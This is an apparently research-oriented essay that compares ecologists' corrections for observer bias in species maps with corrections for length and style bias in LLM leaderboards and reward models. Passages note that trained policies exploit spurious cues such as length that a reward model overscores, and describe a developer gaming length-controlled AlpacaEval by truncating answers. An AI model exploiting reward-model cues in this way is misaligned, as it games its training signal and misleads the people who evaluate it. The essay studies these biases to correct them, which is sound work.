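Here λ(s) is the expected number of reports per square kilometre at place s. The environmental variables, x(s), are rainfall, minimum and maximum temperature, and the number of fires since 1943. The bias covariates, z(s), are the distances to the nearest main road and the nearest urban area. The data determine the functions f and g.

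The second step is to predict with the bias covariates set to the same values, z₀, everywhere:

ln λ*(s) = f(x(s)) + g(z₀)

Warton and colleagues set both distances to zero, so their map shows the reports to expect if every place were next to a road and a town. Holding the distances at other values would give the same pattern, because changing z₀ multiplies every prediction by the same factor. The map is still only relative, because the detection probability is unknown.

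The corrected map predicted more *E. apiculata* in remote areas, such as Wollemi National Park, than the uncorrected one did. To find out whether corrected maps are more accurate, Warton and colleagues tested them for 62 species against systematic surveys, in which botanists had recorded absences as well as presences. They measured how reliably each model's predictions were higher where the species was present than where it was absent.

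The correction improved the predictions for 52 of the 62 species and made them worse for ten, but the average gain was small. That is far more improvements than chance would produce if the species were independent tests, but they aren't quite independent because they share the same roads and survey sites. Warton and colleagues also set each model's complexity to suit the survey data best, so all the methods probably look a little better than they would in ordinary use.

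*E. apiculata* itself gained little, perhaps because it had too few reports to estimate the effect of roads well. Warton and colleagues suggest estimating one bias effect from many species at once, assuming that roads affect the records of every species in the same way.

### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. The judge favours long answers, so developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

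P(model beats baseline on prompt x) = σ(a + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + b d(x))

The term a is the general gap in strength between the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. Because tanh flattens out, increasing an already large difference in length adds little. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues get the adjusted win rate by setting ΔL to zero on every prompt and averaging the resulting probabilities, just as Warton and colleagues set the distance to a road to zero.

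Suppose that a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.3. Leaving out the flattening and the differences between prompts, the adjustment goes like this:

1. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405.
2. Length accounts for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 of that.
3. The remainder is 0.105, and σ(0.105) is about 0.53.

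The adjusted win rate is therefore about 53%, so most of the model's lead was associated with its longer answers. If the length effect were flattened with tanh, length would account for 0.3 × tanh(1), or 0.23, and the adjusted rate would be 54%.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its default answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers up 20 places in the ranking.

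The adjusted win rate was still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the rate for a version of Llama 3 varied between 23% and 29% when the model was asked for answers of different lengths. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a very short answer may leave out something useful.

Dubois and colleagues also found that the adjustment raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07, with 38 models). It also can't show that the adjusted score measures only quality, because Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers too.

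### Style control on the Arena

Chatbot Arena had the same problem with its human voters. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published a correction by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four style differences to the Bradley–Terry model:

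P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists, and the γ terms are the weights on those differences. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, which amounts to setting all the style differences to zero.

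Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

| | Plant map | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Arena style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Where a species grows | Strength of a model | Strength of a model |
| Bias covariates | Distance to roads and urban areas | Difference in length | Differences in length, headings, bold type and lists |
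| Estimate of the bias | Separate for each species | Separate for each model | Shared by all models |
| Level used for comparison | Zero distance | Equal length | Equal style |

Li and colleagues shared the style weights across all models, as Warton and colleagues recommended doing across species. A shared weight draws on far more data, but it will be wrong for any model whose extra words are unusually useful or empty.

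Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention ecology, so the parallel with plant maps is an inference from the formulas. The formulas are similar because all three groups adapted an old idea. Warton and colleagues trace theirs to the analysis of covariance, a statistical method then more than eighty years old. Dubois and colleagues took theirs from research on causal inference. Li and colleagues cite Dubois and colleagues and call the technique standard in statistics.

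The site, now called Arena, still uses this method in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry rating with additional features for style control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction, and the code behind them is public, according to LMArena's *arena rank*. Anyone can compare the two versions to see how much a model's position depends on style.

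In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, without the correction, the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

Arena has also extended the method to biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned one in ten ordinary chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, a model had an advantage if it appeared on the left or came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. When Arena began counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the formula.

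### Taking length out of a reward model

An adjusted ranking doesn't change how anyone trains a model. If developers want a policy that doesn't pad its answers, they have to correct the reward model as well. The simplest way is to split the score into two parts:

r(x, A) = q(x, A) + ℓ(x, A)

Here q is meant to capture quality and ℓ to capture length. The developer fits the sum to the preference pairs, then trains the policy on q alone. *ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model of this kind. It has two "heads", small final layers that read the same internal representation of an answer, and an extra term in the training loss pushes information about length into one of them. The developer discards that head before reinforcement learning.

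Another approach keeps a single score but adds a penalty for dependence on length. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. The developer groups answers by length, and the penalty grows as the model's internal representations of the groups diverge.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compared both approaches with their own method, CausalRM, which doesn't require anyone to name the spurious cue. CausalRM divides the internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. Another network is trained to predict the raters' choice from the unused part, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to collect everything relevant to the choice in the part that produces the score.

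They ran two tests with 7-billion-parameter models. In the first, the reward models had to prefer correct solutions to mathematics problems, and ODIN and the MMD penalty treated length as the known bias. In the second, they planted a cue in HH-RLHF by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared in 30% of both the chosen and the rejected answers, so it no longer indicated the better one. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer on test data from the same source as the training data and from other sources.

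| Reward model | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, other sources | Planted phrase, same source | Planted phrase, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Correcting for length hardly improved accuracy in mathematics. ODIN's gain of 0.2 points on other sources is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the standard model. The corrections helped much more against the planted phrase, which was a strong and artificial cue. Even there, ODIN did no better than InfoRM, a general method that limits how much information the score can use. InfoRM scored 66.8% and 57.3% without any information about the phrase.

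Yang and colleagues also measured how much the average score varied with length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.03 for CausalRM. Some of this variation may come from the problems themselves, because the groups contain solutions to different problems. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and the Bradley–Terry loss determines only the score gaps between answers to the same prompt.

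The uncorrected models in this test gave long solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias. Subtracting points for length would have made this worse. Fitting a length term avoids that mistake because the data determine the term's sign as well as its size.

It isn't obvious why CausalRM resists the planted phrase. The phrase predicted the raters' choices in training, so keeping it in the part that produces the score would help predict those choices. The limits on how much information each part can hold seem to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues removed them, accuracy on the same-source test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

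Better reward models are useful only if they lead to better policies. On mathematics problems from the same source as the training data, a policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. Yang and colleagues didn't report this test for ODIN or the MMD penalty.

### Biases that somebody has noticed

Warton and colleagues had to suspect that roads affected the records, but they didn't need to know how strongly. If rangers had also avoided places with many snakes, the corrected maps would still have been wrong there.

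Preference data has more possible covariates than a map does, and policies can exploit any that the developer leaves out. Arena's list has grown as people noticed new patterns. It began with length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emojis and emotional tone, and the terms for position and company followed in 2026. The automated searches for unnamed cues described earlier could help find new covariates faster.

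However, the covariates are easier to measure in preference data. A program can count the words and headings in every answer exactly, while distance to a main road is only a rough guide to where a ranger walked.

### Ridge-top roads and truncated answers

A model can separate the effect of roads from that of the environment only if the two vary somewhat independently. Near Sydney, main roads tend to run along ridges and people tend to live near the coast, so the bias covariates were moderately correlated with elevation, and through it with climate. Warton and colleagues expect such correlations to be the rule. They make the estimates less precise without necessarily making them wrong. In an ordinary regression with two variables whose correlation is ρ, the standard error of each effect grows by a factor of

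1 / √(1 − ρ²)

That is 1.15 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. At 0.9, an analyst needs about five times as many records for the same precision.

Suppose the model with the 60% win rate always wrote answers exactly one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Nobody could then tell whether it led because its answers were longer or because they were better. AlpacaEval's formula needs the length gap to vary between prompts, so that the fit can show whether the model wins more often where its answers are longer.

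A dishonest developer can exploit this. Dubois and colleagues truncated a set of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a large one, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

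Unlike botanists, who don't usually try to mislead mapmakers, developers have a reason to game a ranking. A policy in training will also move toward any answers that an imperfect correction scores too highly. The correlation between length and quality in the original data may therefore not hold for the answers the corrected model scores.

### When length helps with some questions only

The formula for the plant map adds the effect of the environment to the effect of access. Warton and colleagues say that if the two interact, so that a species' response to rainfall looks different near roads, no method can recover a response free of observer bias. The choice of z₀ would also matter, because a map for places beside a road would show a different pattern from a map for places 10 kilometres away.

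Interactions are very likely in preference data, since some questions call for longer answers than others. Arena's decision about its search ranking is direct evidence that the effect of style depends on the task.

Suppose that the length coefficient should be 0.6 for requests for explanations and 0 for simple facts, and that each makes up half the prompts. A single coefficient fitted to both will be around 0.3. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer on both kinds of prompt and it wins 50% of the comparisons on facts, the adjustment lowers that to 43%, although length had not helped it there. On explanations, the adjustment removes only half of the advantage from length. The errors partly cancel in an overall ranking but not in rankings by topic.

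A developer can reduce this problem by fitting a separate length coefficient for each kind of prompt, though this leaves less data for each. AlpacaEval's separate coefficients for each model help with a different interaction, in which extra words are worth more from some models than from others. But Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method still assumes people want to compare models at equal length. A single adjusted win rate can't show whether the best model at 50 words is also the best at 500.

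### When a good answer needs length

A weed that thrives on disturbed ground may really be more common beside roads. If an ecologist set distance to a road to the same value everywhere, this would remove that real pattern along with the effect of observers' habits. The same problem is far more common in preference data, because more complete answers tend to be longer.

Plant models are also better protected against it. Warton and colleagues measured rainfall and temperature directly and could include them in their model alongside distance to a road. A ranking has no such measurement of each answer's quality, only the model's identity, which captures its average strength. If a model wins more often on prompts where it writes more, the fit attributes the extra wins to length, even when the longer answers were better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of step-by-step reasoning,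 which may make an answer both longer and more accurate.

Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 length coefficient in the earlier example comes from more complete answers and only 0.1 from a preference for length itself. The right adjustment then leaves 0.405 − 0.1 = 0.305, or a win rate of about 58%. The usual adjustment subtracts the full 0.3 and gives 53%, so it removes about five points that came from more complete answers.

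The same difficulty affects reward models with a separate length head. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, argue that content and length vary together in natural answers, so comparing such answers can't isolate the effect of length. They think methods like ODIN may suppress variation in style without separating wordiness from quality. They instead retrain the reward model on counterfactual pairs.

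Counterfactual pairs could also improve the length correction by showing how much padding alone changes a judge's choice. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, a majority of people preferred the padded answer in only 33.7% of pairs (log-odds of −0.68). If ordinary votes by people like these produced a positive length coefficient, it would probably reflect what the extra words contained, and subtracting it would penalise good answers. The reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs (log-odds of +0.41), so a length correction is easier to justify for them. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting for Arena, which could settle how much to subtract for its voters.

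Arena's correction for position doesn't have this problem. Being on the left can't make an answer more accurate, so if Arena assigns the sides at random, the position term measures only the voters' habit, and removing it discards no information about answer quality.

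## Changing which records are compared

Correcting for roads or answer length works only if the cause of the bias can be measured. Ecologists who can't measure it often change which records they compare instead. One method, thinning, discards records from places that people visit too often. Another compares a species with other species recorded by the same kind of people, so that the collectors' habits affect both sides of the comparison. Developers can do much the same with preference pairs, but each method can add a new bias.

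### One record per square

In *Assessing the effect of sample bias correction in species distribution models*, Dubos, Préau and colleagues (2021) thinned records of 79 species of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians from three areas in Europe. They divided each area into squares 200 metres wide and kept one record per species in each square. A pond where birdwatchers report a heron every weekend then counts the same as a pond where someone saw a heron once. They dropped the fifteen species that had fewer than ten records left.

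Thinning removes only the repeats within a square. Dubos and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct for clusters that extend over neighbouring squares. If birdwatchers visit every square around a town and none in the hills, the thinned records will still come from around the town.

For preference data, the simplest equivalent is to limit how many labels one rater can contribute. Suppose one rater supplies 4,000 of 10,000 labels and picks the longer answer 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it 55% of the time. The developer keeps a random 500 of the prolific rater's labels.

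| | Labels | Longer answer chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific rater | 4,000 | 3,200 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 3,300 | 55% |
| All raters, no cap | 10,000 | 6,500 | 65% |
| All raters, cap of 500 | 6,500 | 3,700 | 57% |

The cap lowers the overall rate from 65% to about 57%, which reduces the score gap in favour of length from 0.62 to 0.28 in the Bradley–Terry model. It can't lower the other raters' shared rate of 55%, so the gap would be 0.20 even without the prolific rater.

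The effect on a trained policy may be much smaller. Suppose two answers are equally good and start out equally likely. With β = 0.1, the policy would give the longer one 99.8% of the time without the cap and 94% with it. It would still give the longer one 88% of the time if the prolific rater were removed altogether.

The cap also discards 3,500 labels, more than a third of the dataset. A developer can instead train on every label but give each of the prolific rater's labels one eighth of the normal weight, which again brings the overall rate to 57%.

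A cap gives occasional raters more influence, which is a mistake if the most prolific raters are also the most careful. For example, networks trained on keen volunteers' plant photographs did better than networks trained on casual users' photographs. A cap also doesn't remove habits that several people share, just as thinning doesn't remove clusters that span neighbouring squares. Five raters who learned the job from the same trainer can each stay under the cap and still bring that trainer's preferences into the dataset.

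### Comparing a species with similar species

Rare species often have too few records to discard any. In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) therefore kept the records unchanged and changed what the model compares them with.

Many records show where somebody found a species but not where people looked and found none. To model such data, ecologists compare the recorded places with background points, usually drawn at random from the whole region. If people recorded the species mainly along roads and near towns, the model learns how those places differ from the rest of the region. Where roads follow ridges and towns stand on fertile soil, the model will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil, even if the species doesn't prefer them.

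Phillips and colleagues wanted background points with the same bias as the records. Nobody usually knows exactly where people looked, but records of similar species give a good indication. For a bird, the background can be every place where anyone recorded any bird. This is target-group background. If f(s) is how common the species is at place s, a(s) how common the whole group is, and e(s) how hard people searched, the comparison amounts to

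f(s) e(s) / (a(s) e(s)) = f(s) / a(s)

Comparing records of one species with records of others in its group cancels out search effort without anyone having to measure it, but only if people recorded all the species in the group in the same way. Bird records wouldn't help much with moths, because people find moths at night with lamps.

Phillips and colleagues tested the method on 226 species from six regions, including Ontario, Switzerland and New Zealand. Half the species had 57 records or fewer. They tested the models on separate surveys that had recorded absences as well as presences. Their main measure was the chance that a model gives a higher score to a site with the species than to a site without it, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

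| Modelling method | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Maximum entropy (Maxent) | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Generalised additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |

The choice of background mattered as much as the choice of modelling method, although the gains look small. The gains were largest where the records were most biased, as in Ontario, where most records come from the populous south. Maxent's score for the golden-crowned kinglet, a small bird that lives across much of the province, rose from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.84. In South America, two of the four methods did slightly worse with the target group, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

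Target-group background may also have improved the results by focusing the models on the conditions where the researchers tested them, since many of the survey sites were in the same kinds of places as the records. Phillips and colleagues conclude that correcting for bias is enough to explain the gain for Maxent, but that this overlap probably contributed to the gains for the other three methods.

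### When the correction adds a bias

Search effort cancels in the formula, but a(s) remains, so the result depends on how common the other species are. Warton and colleagues illustrate this with a species that occupies 20% of the grid cells in each of two habitats. It supplies half of all records in the first habitat but only a quarter in the second, because the second has twice as many species. Target-group background would suggest that the species is half as common in the second habitat, so the method replaces observer bias with a bias from species richness.

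In a test on 62 plant species near Sydney, modelling the distance to roads and towns gave better predictions than target-group background for 40 species and worse ones for 22. The average difference was too small to be conclusive, partly because target-group background gave much better predictions for four species.

Botella, Joly and colleagues showed in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches* that the estimate tends towards f/a however unevenly people search, so it is right only if the group as a whole is equally common in every environment. If the group is most common at middle elevations, for example, the correction makes the estimate too low there.

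Botella and colleagues simulated 20,000 records at a time, enough to make chance errors negligible. A species that preferred the same conditions as the rest of the group seemed to tolerate a wider range than it did. One that preferred unusual conditions could seem more confined to them than it was. If people had searched evenly, random background points would have given the right answer, and the correction would have made a sound model worse. They advise choosing a group that is abundant across as many environments as possible.

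Dubos and colleagues tested a related correction that draws more background points from near roads and towns. They invented 21 species with known distributions and simulated records that were more likely to come from accessible places. The correction improved most of the models near Trondheim in Norway and Grote Nete in Belgium, but fewer than 42% of those near Thau in France. It also had less effect when the species' habitat followed the roads. The correction often failed to help, but these results do not show that it does harm.

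### Pairs of equal length

A preference pair already cancels a rater's general strictness, but not a taste for length, because the two answers usually differ in length.

A developer could, for instance, keep only the pairs whose answers differ in length by less than 5%. In the update rule for the Bradley–Terry loss, d would then be close to zero for length, so these pairs would hardly raise or lower the weight on length. They would therefore do little to correct a preference for longer answers that didn't come from the labels, such as the one Wu's reward models showed even after training on random labels.

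Pairs matched on length are also an unrepresentative sample. Two answers about the capital of Peru are more likely to be the same length than two explanations of inflation, so the filter favours short factual questions. It also removes many pairs in which one answer leaves out an important step, because such answers tend to be shorter. The remaining pairs provide little evidence from which a reward model could learn when a longer answer is better.

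A closer equivalent of target-group background would compare one model's long answers with other models' long answers, judged by the same raters. Suppose that when a model's answer is the longer one, it wins 75% of the time on mathematics problems and 65% of the time in casual chat, while other models' longer answers win 75% and 55% of the time. Subtracting the other models' rates removes the raters' shared preference for length, leaving the model with no advantage in mathematics and a 10-point advantage in chat.

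This correction has the same flaw as its ecological counterpart. The other models may win 75% of the time in mathematics because their long solutions are good, not because raters like length. Subtracting that figure treats the quality of those solutions as rater bias. If the other models improve, the model being evaluated will seem to get worse at mathematics even if its answers stay the same, just as the plant seemed rarer where other species were more numerous.

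### Comparing raters only with themselves

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed to learn from the speed of choices, cancels differences between raters by comparing each person's choices only with one another. The method works like this:

1. Sort the choices into strata, groups in which speeds are comparable, such as the choices of one rater.
2. Rank the choices in each stratum from fastest to slowest.
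3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero to the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

Faster choices then tend to get wider score gaps, and the imaginary comparison at the bottom pushes every chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. If a stratum has only one choice, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

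Kaufmann and colleagues simulated groups of people who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data, but it did only slightly better than ordinary training when everyone was in a single stratum. So the strata were important in the simulations, although response time was a poor signal in the real MultiPref data.

The strata correct for differences in how fast raters work, but not for their preference for longer answers. If a rater always picks the longer answer, it wins every comparison in that rater's stratum. Ranking by speed might even strengthen this bias, because a rater who chooses by length will probably decide fastest when one answer is obviously longer. ResponseRank would then give the widest score gaps to the pairs with the largest differences in length.

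### Pairs that neither answer should win

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a spurious cue, with the winner chosen at random. Unlike matched pairs, ties reduce a model's reliance on the cue.

Raters chose the longer answer in 650 of the 1,000 pairs. If a developer adds 1,000 ties, each a pair of equally good answers that differ in length, the longer answer wins about 500 of them. It then wins 1,150 of 2,000 pairs, or 57.5%, and in a reward model that uses only length, the score gap between longer and shorter answers falls from 0.62 to 0.30. Adding 1,000 more pairs from the same raters would leave the gap at 0.62. Because the answers in each tie are equally good, the ties weaken the evidence that length predicts the winner without weakening the evidence that quality does.

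Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved a general version of this for direct preference training, assuming that scores are weighted sums of features and that score gaps are small. With one feature for quality and one for a cue such as length, their formula makes the weight on the cue proportional to

(Q m_c − K m_q) / (Q C − K²)

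Here m_q and m_c are the average differences in quality and in the cue between chosen and rejected answers. Q and C are the averages of the squared differences, and K is the average of the product of the two differences. The cue usually gets some weight if chosen answers have more of it on average, or if differences in the cue go along with differences in quality. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because it leaves all these averages unchanged. Adding ties has the same effect as raising C alone, which increases the denominator and reduces the weight on the cue.

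Ties take time to train on, and some are more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, looked for a way to choose the more useful ones. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, and its effect grows with the gap between the scores. The simplest rule is therefore to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score the ties with it, and keep those with the widest gaps. A more elaborate rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the cue, but it takes far more computation.

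The researchers tested both rules on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using two tasks with planted cues. In one, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, apart from some random variation. The better hotel usually also looked more attractive on seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size. In the other task, the safe answer to a prompt was always the right choice, and it usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one.

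Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs. To make a tie, the researchers copied the winning answer and changed only the irrelevant hotel details or removed the emojis. They made 2,000 ties per task and compared the simple rule with a random selection. The table shows how often the trained models preferred the right answer.

| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with wide gaps | All 2,000 ties |
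|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, cue points to the worse one | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, cue unrelated to quality | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, cue unrelated to safety | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

The tests with an unrelated cue matter because a model that had learned to prefer unattractive lobbies would also do well when the cue pointed to the worse hotel. The simple rule did as well as the elaborate one on hotels and better on emojis. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

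All these models learned from the ordinary pairs and the ties together. Adding ties after a model was already trained worked less well. On the emoji task, further training with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.7% when the cue was unrelated to safety. But the average squared score gap between answers with and without emojis rose from 20.7 to 24.7, compared with 0.7 in the model trained with ties from the start. A developer who finds a shortcut late may therefore have to repeat the original training with ties included.

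### Whether two answers are really tied

The researchers could remove the emojis exactly, but removing padding from a real answer risks changing its content. Moya and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover how to make reliable ties, and they haven't tested the method on natural preference data. They describe another approach, RRM, that takes two answers written for other prompts and treats them as tied because neither addresses the current prompt. Using RRM doesn't require knowing the cue, but the two answers also differ in content, so the theory doesn't apply.

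Two answers with the same content may differ in quality. Careful readers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment mostly rejected the padded version, so choosing the winner of such pairs at random would train a reward model to ignore padding, which readers dislike. Marking the padded answer as the loser, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would be better for those pairs.

A discussion under the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* considers training on ties between answers that look equally good to careful readers. Such ties can make a model rely less on whatever impresses hurried readers, but they can't correct mistakes that careful readers also miss.

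### Tests that share the bias

Developers usually test a reward model on held-back pairs from the same raters who produced its training data, and that test can make a good correction look bad. Phillips and colleagues found the same problem with Maxent models of where species live. When they tested how well the models distinguished places with the species from random places, models trained with random background scored 0.82 and those trained with target-group background scored 0.72. When they instead used places where the species was confirmed absent, target-group background did better, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.73. The sites in the tests were mostly in well-visited areas, so a model could do well on the first measure by predicting where people go.

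Dubos and colleagues found that standard measures on held-back records mostly showed no significant benefit from their correction. They could see the improvement near Trondheim and Grote Nete only because they had invented the species and knew where each one lived.

The same problem arises in the emoji experiment, where adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on new pairs in which the safe answer still usually had more emojis. A developer who looked only at that figure would reject the ties, even though they made the model much better at recognising safe answers when the number of emojis didn't indicate which answer was safe.

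For real preference data, the best available check on a correction would be a few hundred pairs that people judge slowly, with reliable references and no quota. These judgements could contain habits of their own, but they would test the correction better than more labels from the raters whose habits it is meant to remove.

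## Using repeat observations to separate the observer from the thing observed

A volunteer who listens by a pond for three minutes after dark and hears no toads can't tell whether the pond has none or the toads were quiet. Going back on other nights helps, because ponds where the volunteer hears toads on some nights but not others show how often toads go unheard. Repeated judgements of the same preference pair can likewise show how often raters make mistakes, provided the pair has a right answer.

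### Listening for toads

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, turned this idea into what ecologists call an occupancy model. It has two unknowns: ψ, the chance that a species lives at a site, and p, the detection probability on a single visit. If an observer hears toads on only the second of three visits, the probability of that record is

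ψ (1 − p) p (1 − p)

Three silent visits can happen in two ways, because the toads may be present but unheard or may not be there at all:

ψ (1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

Ecologists then look for the values of ψ and p that make the records from all the sites as probable as possible.

Suppose that 60 of 100 ponds have toads, and that an observer has a 40% chance of hearing them on each visit. After three visits to each pond, the observer will have missed the toads at 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the ponds that have them, and heard them at about 47. To estimate the true number from those 47, an ecologist first uses the number of detections at each pond to estimate p, the chance of hearing toads on a single visit if they are there. If p is 0.4, about 26 of the 47 ponds will have one detection, 17 will have two and 4 will have three. If p were 0.8, about half of the ponds with detections would have three. After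 estimating that p is 0.4, the ecologist divides 47 by 0.784, the chance of at least one detection in three visits, and gets about 60.

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on volunteers' records from 29 wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the wetlands, and the model estimated that 49% had toads. The standard error was about 13 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. In simulations, the estimates were reasonably accurate if the detection probability, p, was at least 0.3 with five visits or at least 0.5 with two. When detection was rare, the model sometimes estimated that the species lived at nearly every site.

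The model assumes that no site gains or loses the species between visits, that finding it at one site doesn't affect the chance of finding it at another, and that nobody reports a species that isn't there. Raters clearly violate the last assumption. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) notes that ecologists had paid less attention to false reports than to missed species. In a preference pair the two errors occur together, because a rater who misses the better answer always reports the worse one as better.

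### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, allows for errors in both directions. It treats the right label for each item as hidden and gives every rater their own error rates. For a pair of answers, A and B, the probability of the recorded choices is

P(choices) = π_A ∏ P(choice of rater j | A is better) + π_B ∏ P(choice of rater j | B is better)

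Here π_A and π_B are the shares of pairs in which each answer is better, and each product runs over all the raters who judged the pair. As in the occupancy model, several people report imperfectly on something hidden. But no single vote proves that an answer is better in the way that a single toad call proves that toads are present, so each rater's accuracy has to be estimated from who agrees with whom, which takes at least three raters.

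A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that A and B are better equally often, and that each rater is equally likely to err in either direction. Two raters with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

½ + ½ (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90% for Ann, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carl.

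The calculation depends on the raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose three raters can't judge quality at all, but each picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 68% of pairs of answers, and the model will estimate that all three are 80% accurate, because the hidden label it recovers is which answer is longer.

### Counting what two searchers missed

In a double-observer count, two ecologists watch the same birds at the same time without telling each other what they see. The overlap between their records shows how many birds each one tends to miss. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to trapping. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

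Two people auditing a preference dataset for spurious cues could do this too. Suppose the first auditor finds 20 cues and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's cues. If she also found half of all the cues there are, her 15 are half the total:

N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the auditors found 25 different cues, so about 5 remain unseen. With such small numbers, the standard error is 3 or 4, and the auditors may have missed anywhere from none to about a dozen.

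The estimate will be too low if the auditors share habits. Suppose the dataset has another 30 cues, such as a condescending tone, that neither auditor would think of. One auditor would still find 20 cues and the other 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 30, although the real number is 60. The estimate will also be too low, but by less, whenever the cues that are easy for one auditor to find are also easy for the other, because the overlap is then too large. If the auditors split the work, with one looking at formatting and the other at tone, they will find almost no cues in common, and the estimate will be far too high. The best arrangement is two auditors with different backgrounds who each look for every kind of cue.

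### What an unfinished search might still find

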